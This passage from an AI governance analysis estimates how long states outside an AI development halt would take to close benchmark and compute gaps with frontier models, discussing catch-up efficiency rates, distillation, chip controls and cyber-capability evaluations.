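It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI had found open-weight models six to ten months behind on cyberattacks through most of 2025, so its 2026 result showed a shorter lag. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

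All these lags arose while know-how was spreading fairly freely. Followers could read papers, hire experienced staff, download open-weight models and buy access to closed ones. The figures therefore show how long an outside state with a strong AI industry takes to catch up when the parties restrict little. They do not measure how long the same state would take under restriction, and they are even less informative about a state with few chips.

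### Why a short lag can hide a large gap in compute

Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. In the data behind Epoch AI's comparison, it scored 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. But Moonshot trained it with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Kimi K2.5 was therefore about six months behind American models in ability, but nearly three years behind in training compute.

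Better methods, better data and learning from other models account for the difference between the lag measured on benchmarks and the lag measured in compute. Only the benchmark lag reflects the know-how that has already reached the follower. If the parties could have kept all of that know-how secret, the benchmark lag would have been closer to the compute lag.

Even the benchmark lag depends on how one defines it. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leading model. One can compare it with the leading model that scored just above it, the one that scored just below it, or a smooth trend. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. It came out five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, and more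 than eight months after GPT-5, which scored slightly lower.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months, or eight points, behind the frontier in early 2026. But it also estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, eight points would take about seven months to cover.

A small gap in scores can also correspond to a long lag in time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's estimate that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. Even with a gap that small, the leader may have passed the follower's current score many months earlier.

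The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train for directly. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 matched the leaders on mathematics contests, where every listed model scored at least 95%. But on its private test of translating programs into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview.

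For an agreement on dangerous AI, tests of dangerous abilities are more informative than average scores. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* placed that model roughly at the frontier on coding benchmarks but six to seven months behind on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. A state that wanted a model for cyberattacks would have found Kimi K3 much less useful than its general scores suggest.

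### Whether followers advance faster than threefold a year

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 got almost the same score as GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score would fall more than 100-fold in a year. One pair of models is a poor basis for a rate, and Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but the comparison helps explain why estimates for followers are so much higher than threefold.

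Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the best-known high estimate, about 20-fold a year. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The later one performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

The critic who replied to Scher suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. If a company wastes compute to reach a score first, the next company to reach it will seem very efficient. When Scher repeated the calculation without both models, the weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim about the two models but still thought the method was too sensitive to single models.

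Scher's and the critic's forecasts were closer to each other than their arguments were. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher expected someone to match its score within a year using a twentieth of that compute, and the critic expected it to take about a thirteenth.

Other evidence favours lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated a gain of two- to fivefold a year by comparing GPT-3 with a small OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train but did much better on a general knowledge test.

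A more basic objection is that the high estimates count the compute used to train the follower's model but not the compute used to train its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Its developers could do this only because the teacher already existed. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a known capability, but it does not by itself take a developer beyond the best existing model.

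Whether the high rates apply to an outside state therefore depends on its target. If the dangerous system already exists and the state can query or download it, a rate of 20-fold a year might be realistic, and a 100-fold gap would then last only about 18 months. If nobody has built the system, the state has no model at that level to learn from, and its rate would be nearer the ordinary one.

A rate of 20-fold is also unlikely to last, because a state can learn from a given teacher model only once and no stronger teachers appear under a research ban. Treating distillation as a one-time reduction in the gap is more realistic. If it cuts the gap by a factor of four, from 100 to 25, a state improving 1.5-fold a year needs 7.9 years to close it instead of 11.4.

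### Which inputs are measured and which are guesses

Current lags on benchmarks have been measured, though the results depend on the test and on how lag is defined. Estimates of past efficiency progress, based on real models, range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. Outsiders have to estimate the compute used to train most leading closed models because the companies do not publish it.

The other inputs are guesses. G is unknown because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. The slower values of a are assumptions, since nobody has observed how fast a state's methods improve when other countries try to withhold theirs. Governments can partly observe the growth of a state's compute by tracking chip sales and large data centres, but smuggled and rented chips are harder to count. There is almost no evidence on the yearly chance of a leak, because companies and governments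 learn of only some thefts and disclose fewer.

The most serious of these uncertainties is the value of a. A tenfold error in G changes the estimated delay by half, but using 1.5 for a when the true value is 3 makes the estimate almost three times as long as it should be.

### If the United States and China both join

The remaining states would mostly have few chips and little prospect of getting more. A state whose methods improve twofold a year and whose compute grows by a fifth each year would need about five years to close a 100-fold gap. If its methods improve only 1.5-fold a year and its compute shrinks by a tenth, it would need about 15 years. If its methods improve 1.3-fold a year and its compute shrinks at the same rate, it would need 29.

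The longer estimates could easily prove too high. MIRI warns that even a few experienced researchers who move to an outside state could help its programme disproportionately. If they raised its progress from 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold, the longest estimate would fall by 14 years. One discovery as large as the transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimated as a 7.2-fold saving, would cut the 15-year estimate by more than six years. A delay of 15 or 29 years is too uncertain to plan on, but a delay of several years seems plausible while the chip controls hold.

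Scher and colleagues guess that a US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would last only a couple of years, but they are referring to the next closest developer, not a state with few chips. If efficiency triples each year and the developer's chip supply stays constant, a two-year wait implies that it starts with a ninth of the computing power it needs. That developer would probably be in a rich country with large data centres, and the parties would gain much more by persuading that country to join than by hiding methods from it.

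### If a major power stays outside

A power such as China would start with a smaller gap, more chips and its own research. Suppose it needs ten times the compute it has and its compute grows by half each year. If its methods also improve threefold a year, it closes the gap in 1.5 years. If secrecy slows that improvement to 2.5-fold, it needs 1.7 years, and the parties gain less than three months. Slowing it to twofold would gain them about seven months, but so large a slowdown is hard to imagine for a country whose laboratories publish methods that American companies use.

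If the parties keep advancing in secret, they can instead try to lengthen the lag. If their efficiency improves threefold a year and the outside power's improves 2.5-fold, with hardware growing equally on both sides, the lag grows by at most about two months a year. Starting from Epoch AI's average of seven months, it would reach roughly a year after two and a half years. A pause by the United States alone would not lengthen the lag.

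Hardware could change these figures more than secrecy could. Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed fairly constant because the gap in compute has too. It considers that gap unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, given export controls and China's difficulty in making advanced chips. American companies are also building data centres at enormous scale, and Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening. After those two or three years, Chinese chip production could catch up. Epoch AI adds that companies with more compute can run more AI systems to speed up their own research, which could lengthen the lag even if the gap in compute stays the same.

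If a major power outside the agreement released a dangerous system with open weights, the model could also become irrelevant for every other outside state, because it measures how long a state needs to train such a system for itself. The other states would need only enough chips to run the released system. A state that would have needed 15 years to close the gap could have the system on the day of release. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.
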